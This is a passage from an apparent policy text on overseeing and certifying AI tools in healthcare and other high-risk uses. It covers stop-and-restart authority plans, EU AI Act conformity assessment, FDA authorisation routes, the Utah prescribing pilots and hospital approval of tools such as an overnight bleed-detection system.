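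Suppose the hospital reprimands the radiologist for stopping the tool needlessly. The penalty for leaving a faulty tool running would be ten times as severe, but the hospital traces such faults back to the person on duty only one time in five. Her average penalty for waiting when the tool is faulty is therefore only twice her penalty for stopping it when it is fine, so she protects herself best by waiting until she is at least one-third sure that it is faulty.

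The hospital might respond by making the penalty for a missed fault ten times larger. If nothing else changed, she would stop once she was about 5 per cent sure of a fault. But the hospital usually traces a missed fault to her through her own notes, so the larger penalty gives her a strong reason to leave her doubts out of them. If only one fault in 50 leads back to her, she is again best off waiting until she is one-third sure, and the hospital has lost its record of her doubts. Dropping the reprimand for needless stops is cheaper and works much better.

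Bauer's formal model concerns penalties on companies, so it is not evidence about fining overseers. In the model, a provider promises to keep competent people ready to step in when its AI fails. Clients cannot see whether those people exist, so the provider backs the promise with money. The sum must exceed the client's loss because the client cannot always prove the failure. If a failure costs £100,000 and the client can prove it half the time, the provider has to promise £200,000. Failures are harder to prove if the client checks the work with a tool built on the same AI model, since both may miss the same error.

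Courts may refuse to enforce a sum far above the loss. English courts ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer describes how this test could become circular, because courts would enforce large sums only if they saw a genuine market in human backup, and that market needs courts that enforce large sums. The market can also collapse if insurers withdraw from AI risks for long enough, and it may not recover when they return.

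In this model, oversight suffers when the penalties companies can credibly promise are too small. A computer has checked the core of the mathematics, but the result depends on numbers Bauer chose from legal sources rather than measured, and Bauer knows of no court that has yet recognised this interest. Bauer also runs a compliance firm, which could benefit if companies worried more about such promises. The practical suggestion is still sensible. The company that decides how many overseers to employ should have much more money at stake than the person who has to press the button.

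### An authority plan for one night

The one-page plan below is for the hospital with the overnight bleed tool. The medical director signs it before the first shift.

1. **Who may stop the tool.** The duty radiologist or the radiographer running the scanner may stop it at any time, without permission and without proof. The emergency doctor can't stop it, but can have any patient's scan read at once.
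2. **What happens next.** The flags disappear and the list returns to order of arrival. The radiologist reads every unread scan that night, starting with any patient the emergency doctor is worried about. If more than six are waiting, a second radiologist starts reading from home.
3. **Whom they tell.** The person who stopped the tool tells the emergency department straight away and phones the on-call clinical safety officer within ten minutes. If nobody answers, the hospital's night manager takes over the calls. The tool stays off either way.
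4. **Who may restart it.** Only the clinical safety officer may do so, after looking at the scans that caused the doubt and the tool's log. If the cause is still unknown, the tool stays off until the morning.
5. **What protects them.** Nobody may discipline, mark down or reassign a person for a stop made in good faith, even if it was needless. The safety officer records the reason and thanks them for the report. Deliberate misuse is the only exception, and the medical director has to show it.
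6. **What happens if the provider disagrees.** Either side can have the tool stopped, but only the hospital can restart it. If the dispute lasts beyond the morning, the medical director decides in writing, after hearing from the provider and from a radiologist who works nights.

Stopping is deliberately easier than restarting. Toyota has long run its car factories on a similar principle. Any worker can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if nobody solves the problem in time. At the hospital's own threshold of 2 per cent, about 50 stops would be needless for each necessary one. A manager who sees 50 false alarms will be tempted to ask staff to be more careful, and the fifth item is meant to prevent this. If needless stops become too great a burden, the hospital should reduce that burden, for instance by paying for more cover at night, before it makes stopping harder.

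The sixth item needs the most thought, because the two sides can disagree in either direction. Suppose the hospital stops the tool after two missed bleeds and the provider replies that two misses are within the normal range. The provider may be right about the statistics, but the hospital would have to explain a third miss to a family, so the tool stays off while the hospital reviews recent scans. The provider loses very little by waiting, as long as the contract does not charge the hospital for stopping.

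In the other case, the provider finds a fault and wants the tool switched off, but the hospital is short of staff and would like to keep it running. The hospital should switch it off first and argue afterwards. The Automated Vehicles Act similarly lets the government suspend an authorisation on suspicion while it investigates.

It is harder to decide whether the provider should be able to switch the tool off remotely. Under NSPM-11, US agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum followed a dispute in February between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over, among other things, the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. For a hospital, a complete ban on remote shutdown would go too far, since the provider may be the first to learn of a dangerous fault. But if the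 tool stops at 3 am and nobody tells the radiologist, she may assume that it has found nothing to flag. The contract should therefore require a phone call to the duty radiologist before any remote stop and a clear message on her screen as soon as it takes effect.

The second item in a bank's plan has to specify what happens to the waiting payments. In a shuttle bus's plan, it has to specify where the bus may stop and who stays in contact with the passengers until somebody reaches them.

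The hospital should test the plan on an ordinary night with an agency radiologist who has never met the safety officer. Someone asks her to stop a test copy of the tool and times her. She may not have the password, the phone number on the page may belong to someone who has left, or the night manager may tell her to wait until morning. These problems are easy to fix, and the hospital should do so before it leaves any unflagged scan until the next shift.

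## Certification: who examines the evidence and what a certificate covers

The hospital now has a safety case, test results for its radiologists and a plan for switching the bleed tool off, but most of the evidence about the tool still comes from the company that sells it. Certification is meant to have somebody else examine that evidence. How much this adds depends on who examines it, who pays them and what they look at.

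### Three kinds of examiner

| | The provider itself | A private body with state accreditation | A regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The provider | The provider, which usually also chooses the body | The provider through fees, often with taxpayers |
| Who sees the evidence | The provider's staff, and an authority if it asks | The body's assessors, and an authority if it asks | The regulator's staff |
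| Who can refuse | Nobody outside the company before sale, though an authority can order the product off the market later | The body, by withholding the certificate | The regulator |

A provider's declaration about its own product still has some value, since the company is legally responsible for what it signs.

Private bodies can hire more specialists than most regulators, but they are paid by the companies they examine. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013) reports that these auditors found 7 per cent of factories over the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other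 people recheck some readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. European certifiers work under closer supervision, so the gap is probably smaller there, but the provider usually still chooses and pays the certifier.

An honest examiner can also look at the wrong thing. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the certifier TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system. The auditors announced their visits and did not test the implants. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that they had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices. EU law on medical devices now requires unannounced audits.

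A regulator has no customers to lose, but it often has too few engineers and may let the company do part of the examination itself, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### The two routes into the EU's high-risk class

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before sale. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways.

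The first is product law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as medical devices and lifts. AI that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product law requires an outside body to examine the product. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone.

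The second route is a list of uses in Annex III, which includes credit scoring and safety components for managing road traffic. A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it does a narrow clerical task. The provider must then record its reasons and register the system. A credit-scoring model does not qualify because it profiles individuals. The Commission has drafted classification guidelines for borderline cases, summarised in the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

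The route largely determines who examines the system. A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that a national authority has judged competent and independent enough to carry out conformity assessments.

| System | Route | Who examines it under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight bleed tool | Product law on medical devices | A notified body |
| Credit-scoring model | Listed use | The provider |
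| Safety component that controls traffic lights | Listed use | The provider |
| Call-centre software that infers customers' emotions from their voices | Listed use, biometrics | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards |
| Model that holds suspicious payments | Neither; the credit-scoring entry leaves out fraud detection | Nobody |
| Driving software for a shuttle bus | Vehicle law, outside most of the Act | Nobody; vehicle authorities apply their own rules |

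The bleed tool might also fall under Annex III, which covers the triage of emergency patients. Regulation 2026/1744 settles such overlaps by having the provider follow the procedure in the product law.

Providers of traffic-light software examine it themselves, which seems odd because a fault can kill. The Act's drafters limited outside examination at first because few certifiers had experience with such systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the Commission can later extend outside examination to the other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

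### The technical file and what happens to it

Whoever examines the system works from the technical file. It describes the system's intended use and version, how the developers trained it, the data they used, the test results, the known risks and the human oversight measures. Smaller companies can use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The file must include an assessment of the oversight measures that Article 14 requires, but it doesn't have to include a measurement of how often overseers catch the system's errors.

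Under self-assessment, the provider makes three checks set out in the Act and reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical file to see whether the product meets its requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match the file. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules. Perhaps no outsider reads the file unless something goes wrong.

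Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines a company's quality system and technical file, and returns for regular audits. It can inspect the training and test data, require more tests, or run its own. If it refuses to approve a quality system, it must tell other notified bodies, so the company cannot apply to another one without the refusal being known. Its certificates last at most five years for AI in products and four years for listed uses.

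Regulation 2026/1744 makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for the outside examination of some systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly. Because the provider does not choose its examiner, this arrangement removes one of the two problems in Gujarat, but it covers few systems other than biometric ones.

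A body that can competently assess one kind of AI may not be able to assess another, so the same Regulation introduced codes for what each notified body may examine, with separate codes for images, generative AI and newer types such as agents. A body with the code for images could be suitable for assessing the bleed tool but might not be authorised to assess a chatbot. Until the new designations are in place, bodies that already examine medical devices and other listed products may assess the AI in them if they meet certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

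### Harmonised standards

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and effective oversight, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write these standards and then publishes a reference to each in the EU's Official Journal. If a system meets such a standard, authorities must presume that it complies with the law unless they can show otherwise.

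This presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, as the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* makes clear. For example, a provider that follows a standard on record-keeping gains no presumption about accuracy. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to make its own case that it complies.

The standards are very late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 that it later extended to August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. At the time of that update, there was one harmonised standard, and the rest were still in development. That standard, EN 18286, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system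 for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect by saying that it "changes everything". The standard helps to show that a company works in an orderly way, but it sets no requirement for how many bleeds a tool must find. It also does not exempt a biometric system from examination by a notified body, because an exemption would require standards for the system itself.

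To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation goes well. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. When the vote is skipped, comments from the consultation have to wait for the next version, so a known weakness could stay in a standard that already carries legal weight.

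The people who write these standards also have much more influence than most of the public realises. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* reports a civil society group's complaint that the standards organisations do not have to name these people, do not publish minutes and do not represent interests evenly. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that the Ombudswoman had asked the Commission for more openness.

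### New dates, and whether the delay was right

Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules:

| | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

It also moved machinery, such as a robot that carries linen around a hospital, out of the Act's main requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the change as a way to avoid overlapping rules. Whether people near such robots will be as well protected depends on requirements the Commission has yet to write.

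Supporters of the delay argue that companies could not sensibly comply without standards, and that many countries had not set up their authorities. Parliament approved the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on the supporting tools being ready, but the final law has fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This lets companies plan, but if the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in 2027.

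Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU's changes were mostly cosmetic and only gained it time.

The delay also leaves people without the rules' protections for 16 months longer, including anyone refused a loan because of a badly tested model. The lack of standards is a fairly weak reason to delay the rules for credit scoring, because the provider examines itself either way and can write its own criteria. It is a better reason for biometric systems and medical devices, where notified bodies would otherwise have to invent criteria case by case.

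The treatment of older systems may matter more than the delay. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a bleed tool before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without an assessment under the Act until it significantly changes the design, though medical device law still applies. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. The exception for older systems gives companies a reason to launch early and put off improvements, so a hospital that buys such a tool should ask in the contract for the evidence a newer one would need.

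### Certificates for organisations

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems. To get a certificate, a company needs an AI policy, named responsibilities, a procedure for assessing risks, internal audits and a way to correct problems. The company pays a certification body, whose auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records. Certificates usually run for three years, with a smaller audit each year.

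This is useful evidence about the organisation. A hospital wants a provider that follows up complaints and does not release updates on a whim. But a buyer may not infer any of the following from the certificate:

- **That the product is accurate.** The auditors check whether the company has a process for testing its models. They do not have to test one themselves, and the standard sets no acceptable error rate.
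- **That the audit covered this product.** The company chooses the scope. A certificate for "scheduling software developed in Dublin" says nothing about a bleed tool from the same company's office in Boston.
- **That the product complies with the EU AI Act.** ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so it gives no presumption of conformity.
- **That the hospital will use the product well.** The provider's certificate does not cover the night shift.

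### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. The software involved, MCAS, was conventional and not trained on data, but the failures in its certification could easily happen with AI.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added MCAS to push the nose down in that situation. MCAS took its reading from one of two sensors on the outside of the aircraft. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

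The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the examination on its behalf. This is common in aviation, because manufacturers know their aircraft best and regulators cannot hire enough specialists. But those employees depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, which a committee of the US House of Representatives later obtained, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure.

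Boeing assumed that if MCAS moved the nose by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within about four seconds. It therefore rated the failure below catastrophic, which allowed the design to rely on a single sensor. But in a 2012 Boeing simulator session, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other warnings a bad sensor sets off. On the real flights, the pilots' controls shook and the instruments disagreed about speed and altitude.

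The four-second figure was a claim about how an overseer would perform, like a hospital's claim that its radiologist will catch a bleed the AI misses. Boeing had some evidence against the claim and had never tested it under realistic conditions.

During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The FAA group that decided on pilot training did not learn of the extension in time, so some of the examiners had assessed an earlier version of the system. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022.

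Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot overpower the pilots. The FAA required simulator training before the aircraft returned in late 2020. Congress then passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and protects employees who examine designs on the FAA's behalf from interference. The FAA must now itself review the assumptions about human behaviour before it can delegate certain findings on critical design features.

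That last rule is probably the best one for AI regulators to copy. It is harder to tell how well the law protects employees. An expert panel created by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against employees but had not eliminated them.

### Checks on any AI certificate

Suppose the provider of the overnight bleed tool sends the hospital a certificate. Somebody should compare it with the hospital's description of the use and the software on the radiologist's screen:

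| Check | What to look for | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The same version number as on the screen | The examiner assessed 2.0 and the hospital runs 2.1 |
| Intended use | The hospital's patients, scanners and staffing | The certificate covers ordering the queue, but the hospital leaves unflagged scans until morning |
| Standard | Its number, year and subject | It is a standard for management systems |
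| Examiner's independence | Who chose and paid the examiner, and who accredited it for this type of AI | The examiner also advised the provider on how to pass |
| Evidence seen | Which tests the examiner ran, and which it only read about | It read a summary of tests on the provider's own scans |
| Expiry | The end date, and which changes end it sooner | The provider has retrained the model since |
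| The human part | A measured catch rate, with ordinary users under normal conditions | The file says that a qualified radiologist reviews every scan |

Most certificates are a page or two long and will not contain all of this information. The hospital should ask the provider for the examiner's report, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. If the provider refuses, the hospital can still ask the examiner whether the certificate is valid and which version of the system it covers.

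A mismatch does not always rule the tool out. If the only difference between 2.0 and 2.1 is a larger font, a written explanation from the provider may be enough. If nobody has tested the human oversight, the hospital can do so itself by planting errors during an ordinary night shift. It should not rely on a certificate to justify leaving unflagged scans until morning if the certificate does not cover that practice.

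## Authorising AI in a hospital

Before the overnight bleed tool can be used on patients in an American hospital, the FDA must authorise its sale and the hospital must approve its use by staff. The FDA judges the product mostly from the company's own tests and does not review how the hospital staffs its night shifts.

### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The class, and whether something similar is already on sale, largely determine the company's route:

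| Route | When it applies | What the company has to show | Usual evidence for an AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already on the market | The new device has the same intended use, and its technical differences raise no new kind of safety question | Accuracy on a few hundred stored scans |
| De Novo | Nothing similar exists, and the risk is low to moderate | General rules, plus special ones for this type of device, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | More testing, sometimes with clinicians using the tool |
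| Premarket approval | The risk is high | The device itself is safe and effective, on valid scientific evidence | Clinical trials and an inspection of how the company makes it |

In February 2018 the FDA authorised ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries on brain scans and alerts a specialist, through the De Novo route. Its maker, Viz.ai, had tested it on 300 scans. The decision created a new category of device, so companies with tools that flag bleeds could take the easier 510(k) route by comparing their products with ContaCT, or later with one another. This route is quick, but the companies in such a chain of comparisons can all be authorised without showing that patients do better with their tools.

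By December 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices, according to AdvaMed, an association of device makers. The FDA authorised nearly all of them through the 510(k) route.

### Software that needs no FDA decision

A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
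2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as patient records and guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's judgement with recommendations and does not replace it.
4. It lets her check the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

The bleed tool fails the first condition. A program that reads a patient's record, suggests an antibiotic and shows the guideline behind the suggestion could meet all four. Under guidance from January 2026, the FDA also generally chooses not to regulate such software if it offers only one recommendation because only one makes clinical sense, but software that advises patients never qualifies.

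Whether the FDA regulates a piece of software can change as the software's functions change. A tool that transcribes a doctor's notes, for example, would probably not be regulated until it also started producing diagnoses (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

The fourth condition concerns what the company designed the software to allow. A doctor with 90 seconds per patient may never open the guideline, and the FDA will not find out. The hospital's review may be the only independent review of exempt software.

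Models that hospitals build for themselves also fit the rules poorly. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both treating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

### An exam for generative AI

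If the provider adds a generative AI feature that drafts the radiologist's report, the feature may word the same finding differently each time. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA doubts its usual method, testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs, is practical when there are so many of both.

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA therefore considers assessing such devices somewhat as doctors are assessed, with an exam followed by observation at work. The paper is not even draft guidance, and the FDA left open whether it has the legal power to do any of this. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, key guidance took several years to arrive, and companies learned from individual decisions what the FDA would accept.

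The exam, which the FDA calls benchmarking, has ten elements, and the device's use and risk determine which ones apply. The elements below come from the list that Innolitics published. The questions apply them to the report-drafting feature:

| Element | A question for the report-drafting feature |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Does the draft tell the reader to phone the emergency doctor about a large bleed? |
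| Staying within its scope | Does it decline to plan surgery, without refusing ordinary requests? |
| Admitting uncertainty | Does it say when a bright spot could be either blood or calcium? |
| Clinical knowledge | Does it follow current guidelines? |
| Gathering and analysing information | Does it keep looking after the first finding? |
| Numbers and measurements | Is the volume of the bleed right, and in the right unit? |
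| Communication | Can a tired junior doctor understand it, and does its tone discourage checking? |
| Consistency | Does the same scan give the same finding 20 times in a row? |
| Performance across groups | Is it as accurate for a woman of 90 as for a man of 40? |
| Acting through other software, if it can | Does it wait for a person before sending the report? |

The company would have to test the finished product, including its instructions, safeguards and user interface. A good score for the underlying language model would not be enough, because any of these can change the result. The company would set the pass mark beforehand, and the grader, even if it is another language model, would be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA also asks whether outside bodies could keep secret test sets. That seems important,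 because a language model may have been trained on any public exam.

After the exam comes clinical confirmation, for which the paper lists five approaches. They become more rigorous, and expose patients to more risk, roughly in this order:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The feature drafts reports for last year's scans, and experts compare them with what the patients turned out to have.
2. **Shadow deployment.** It drafts reports on live cases, and nobody treating the patients sees them.
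3. **Standardised patient interactions.** Trained actors play patients. This is useless for a report drafter but probably the best early test of a chatbot.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge its output on real cases, sometimes without knowing who or what wrote it.
5. **Prospective study.** Staff use it on new patients, and researchers measure what happens, sometimes after assigning patients at random.

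A low-risk device might never need the fifth. But a company whose product talks to patients should go beyond the exam, because the models in the British chatbot study helped people far less than the models' own scores suggested.

Since a report has no single correct wording, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) notes that it is unclear how an average clinician would work as a standard in a lawsuit. The device arguably ought to be better than the median radiologist, because it repeats the same mistake in every hospital that buys it, while radiologists make different mistakes, each on their own patients.

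Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. She is largely right, but a common test would let reviewers compare products, which they can hardly do when each company designs its own.

### What doctors, companies and patients answered

Companies mostly objected to the word "competency". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a broad claim of competence would suggest human-like ability that the device lacks. The Chamber wants tests of specific tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognising when to escalate, and a statement of where the system is unreliable. These changes would improve the proposal without altering it much, because most of the ten elements could be rewritten as tests of specific tasks.

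After an FDA meeting in November 2024, the device makers' trade group AdvaMed said the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology asked for updated routes to authorisation (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers held responsible. The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation, but leaves most of the hard questions open.

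*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients were among those who commented on the paper. Their position was clearer in an earlier FDA consultation on how AI devices perform in real use. MedTech Dive reported that patients asked for stronger reporting once devices are on the market. Medical groups said that reporting was the manufacturers' job, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on existing rules. Patients have good reason to want stronger reporting, because they are the least likely of the three groups to learn that a tool made a mistake in their own case.

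### Licensing AI like a doctor

Some researchers want clinical AI to do more than pass an exam. Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require "Clinical Licensure" of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026) describes a proposal by Eric Bressman, an internist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues to license clinical AI in a similar way to doctors. The FDA's paper cites two similar proposals. Supporters of these proposals consider generative AI too broad, changeable and opaque for the current device rules. They would copy medical training, licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic reassessment and public reporting.

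The best part of the idea is supervised practice, in which the checks on a junior doctor become lighter as her record grows.

An exam result is weaker evidence about a model than about a person. Someone who can explain when a blood thinner is dangerous can nearly always read a weight in kilograms, so examiners don't test it. A language model may explain the danger perfectly and still misread the weight. Licensing also works partly because doctors can lose their licence and, with it, their living. A model can't be penalised in this way, so any penalty has to fall on the provider. The provider can also replace the model overnight, which is rather like sending a different doctor to work under the same licence.

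It is also unclear who would issue the licence. In the United States, states license doctors and the FDA authorises devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

Many doctors oppose independent licences for AI on principle. A resolution put to the American Medical Association (2026) called for model laws to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling such licences for AI "providers". Doctors' financial interest in the matter does not make their objections wrong. Another resolution, quoted in Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), called for the association to study how regulators might license autonomous clinical AI.

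### The Utah pilots

Utah is already trying supervised practice. In January 2026 the state let AI from the company Doctronic renew common prescriptions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI could continue alone. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, responded in a newspaper article that physicians must trust that such systems "have been rigorously evaluated" before use (quoted in Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

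A second pilot began on 5 October. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes an AI from Nolla Health that issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin. Oversight loosens in two steps. If nobody has seen a serious error by then, the rule of three gives these bounds:

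| Prescriptions | What a doctor does | 95 per cent upper bound on serious errors when the stage starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each one before it goes out | None |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each one afterwards | About 3 per cent |
| From 501 | Checks a sample every week | About 0.6 per cent |

The first 100 prescriptions are a weak test, because an AI that makes a serious error in 1 per cent of prescriptions has a 37 per cent chance of making none in the first 100. If the true rate of serious errors were 3 per cent, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a seriously wrong prescription before a doctor looked at it.

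For acne creams, the first loosening is still defensible. The worst likely errors are missing an allergy, prescribing a retinoid cream to a pregnant woman, or treating a rash that isn't acne. If the doctor reviews each prescription within a day or so, the patient can usually stop using the cream before it does much harm. The same 3 per cent would be unacceptable for a blood thinner, because a day may be too long to wait for the review.

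The second loosening is harder to justify. In a 2012 study of British general practice, Tony Avery and colleagues found a severe error in about one prescription in 550. Showing that the AI is no worse would take about 1,650 prescriptions without a severe error, more than three times as many as the pilot requires. The AI should arguably do better than those doctors, since they were prescribing every kind of medicine, often to very ill people.

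The bounds also hold only if the reviewing doctor notices every serious error. If she catches half of them, the real upper bound after 500 prescriptions is 1.2 per cent. Some errors don't show up in a review. Acne creams take weeks to work, so a popular service could reach 500 prescriptions before the first patient knows whether hers was right.

The protection the weekly sample gives depends on its size. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and 0.6 per cent are seriously wrong. A doctor who checks 20 of them each week has an 11 per cent chance of seeing a serious error that week. On average she would need about nine weeks to find one, and by then more than 50 patients would have received a seriously wrong prescription. If she checked 100 a week, she would need about two weeks.

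In a safer version of the pilot, every prescription would be reviewed until about 1,650 had gone out and at least two months had passed. This review period would restart when the provider changed the model or added a medicine. Doctronic already does part of this by counting each class separately. Smaller patient groups would also need separate counts, because finding no serious errors among 30 patients with dark skin still leaves an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the serious error rate for such patients.

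### Why the hospital needs its own approval

The best-known cautionary case is a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic built it into its electronic patient record software, and hundreds of American hospitals used it without FDA clearance. In "External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients" (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

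Epic had reported that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it between 76 and 83 per cent of the time. In Michigan the figure was 63 per cent, where chance would give 50. At the alert level the researchers used, the model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. Staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but they were only 7 per cent of all patients with sepsis.

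Epic replied that hospitals should tune the model before using it, and later released a version that hospitals could train on their own patients' data. The 2021 figures therefore don't measure the model Epic sells now, and they come from one hospital system. But Michigan found the problem using records it already had, and any hospital with a few years of records could have made the same check before switching on the alerts.

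FDA clearance would not have removed the need for the hospital's own authorisation. The agency cannot know that a particular hospital's scanner leaves out slices, that its night radiologist covers two sites, or that unflagged scans wait until morning. Surgeons likewise need both a licence and privileges from the hospital.

### The NHS's two safety standards

England has put this division of work into rules. DCB0129 applies to the company that makes a health IT system, and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. Each has to keep a log of hazards, write a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer is a registered clinician, such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, with training in managing clinical risk, and has to approve the safety documents.

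The company's hazard log and the hospital's should differ. The company might record that a missed bleed causes a short delay because a radiologist reads every scan within an hour. The hospital's safety officer knows whether that is true at night in her hospital. If it isn't, she has to rate the hazard again and find a way to control it, or refuse to approve the system.

Many NHS organisations do not follow the standards. Oskrochi and colleagues (2025) sent NHS organisations freedom-of-information requests about the digital tools they had deployed and found that only about a quarter of the tools were fully assured. For most of the tools, nobody could show that both sides had done the work, though a missing document does not prove that a tool is dangerous. The figure covers all sorts of software, much of it without AI. The standards are already legally binding, so giving safety officers enough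 time to do their work would probably achieve more than a stricter rule.

### An approval sequence for the bleed tool

Suppose the hospital has decided that a radiologist will read every scan within an hour, with a timer to enforce it. Its approval could then run through seven stages. The limits are examples, and the hospital should fix its own before it sees any results:

| Stage | What the hospital does | Stop if |
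|---|---|---|
| 1. Papers | Compares the FDA clearance with its own description of the use and the version on offer | The clearance does not cover the planned use |
| 2. Stored scans | Runs the tool on 300 recent bleeds and 1,000 scans without one | It misses more than 24 bleeds, or flags more healthy scans than staff can check |
| 3. Shadow deployment | Runs it on live scans for eight weeks, with the flags hidden | More than one result in 100 takes over ten minutes, or the misses cluster on one scanner |
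| 4. Staff and tool together | Plants errors during normal shifts | The catch rate is below the pass mark, or radiologists do worse with the tool than without it |
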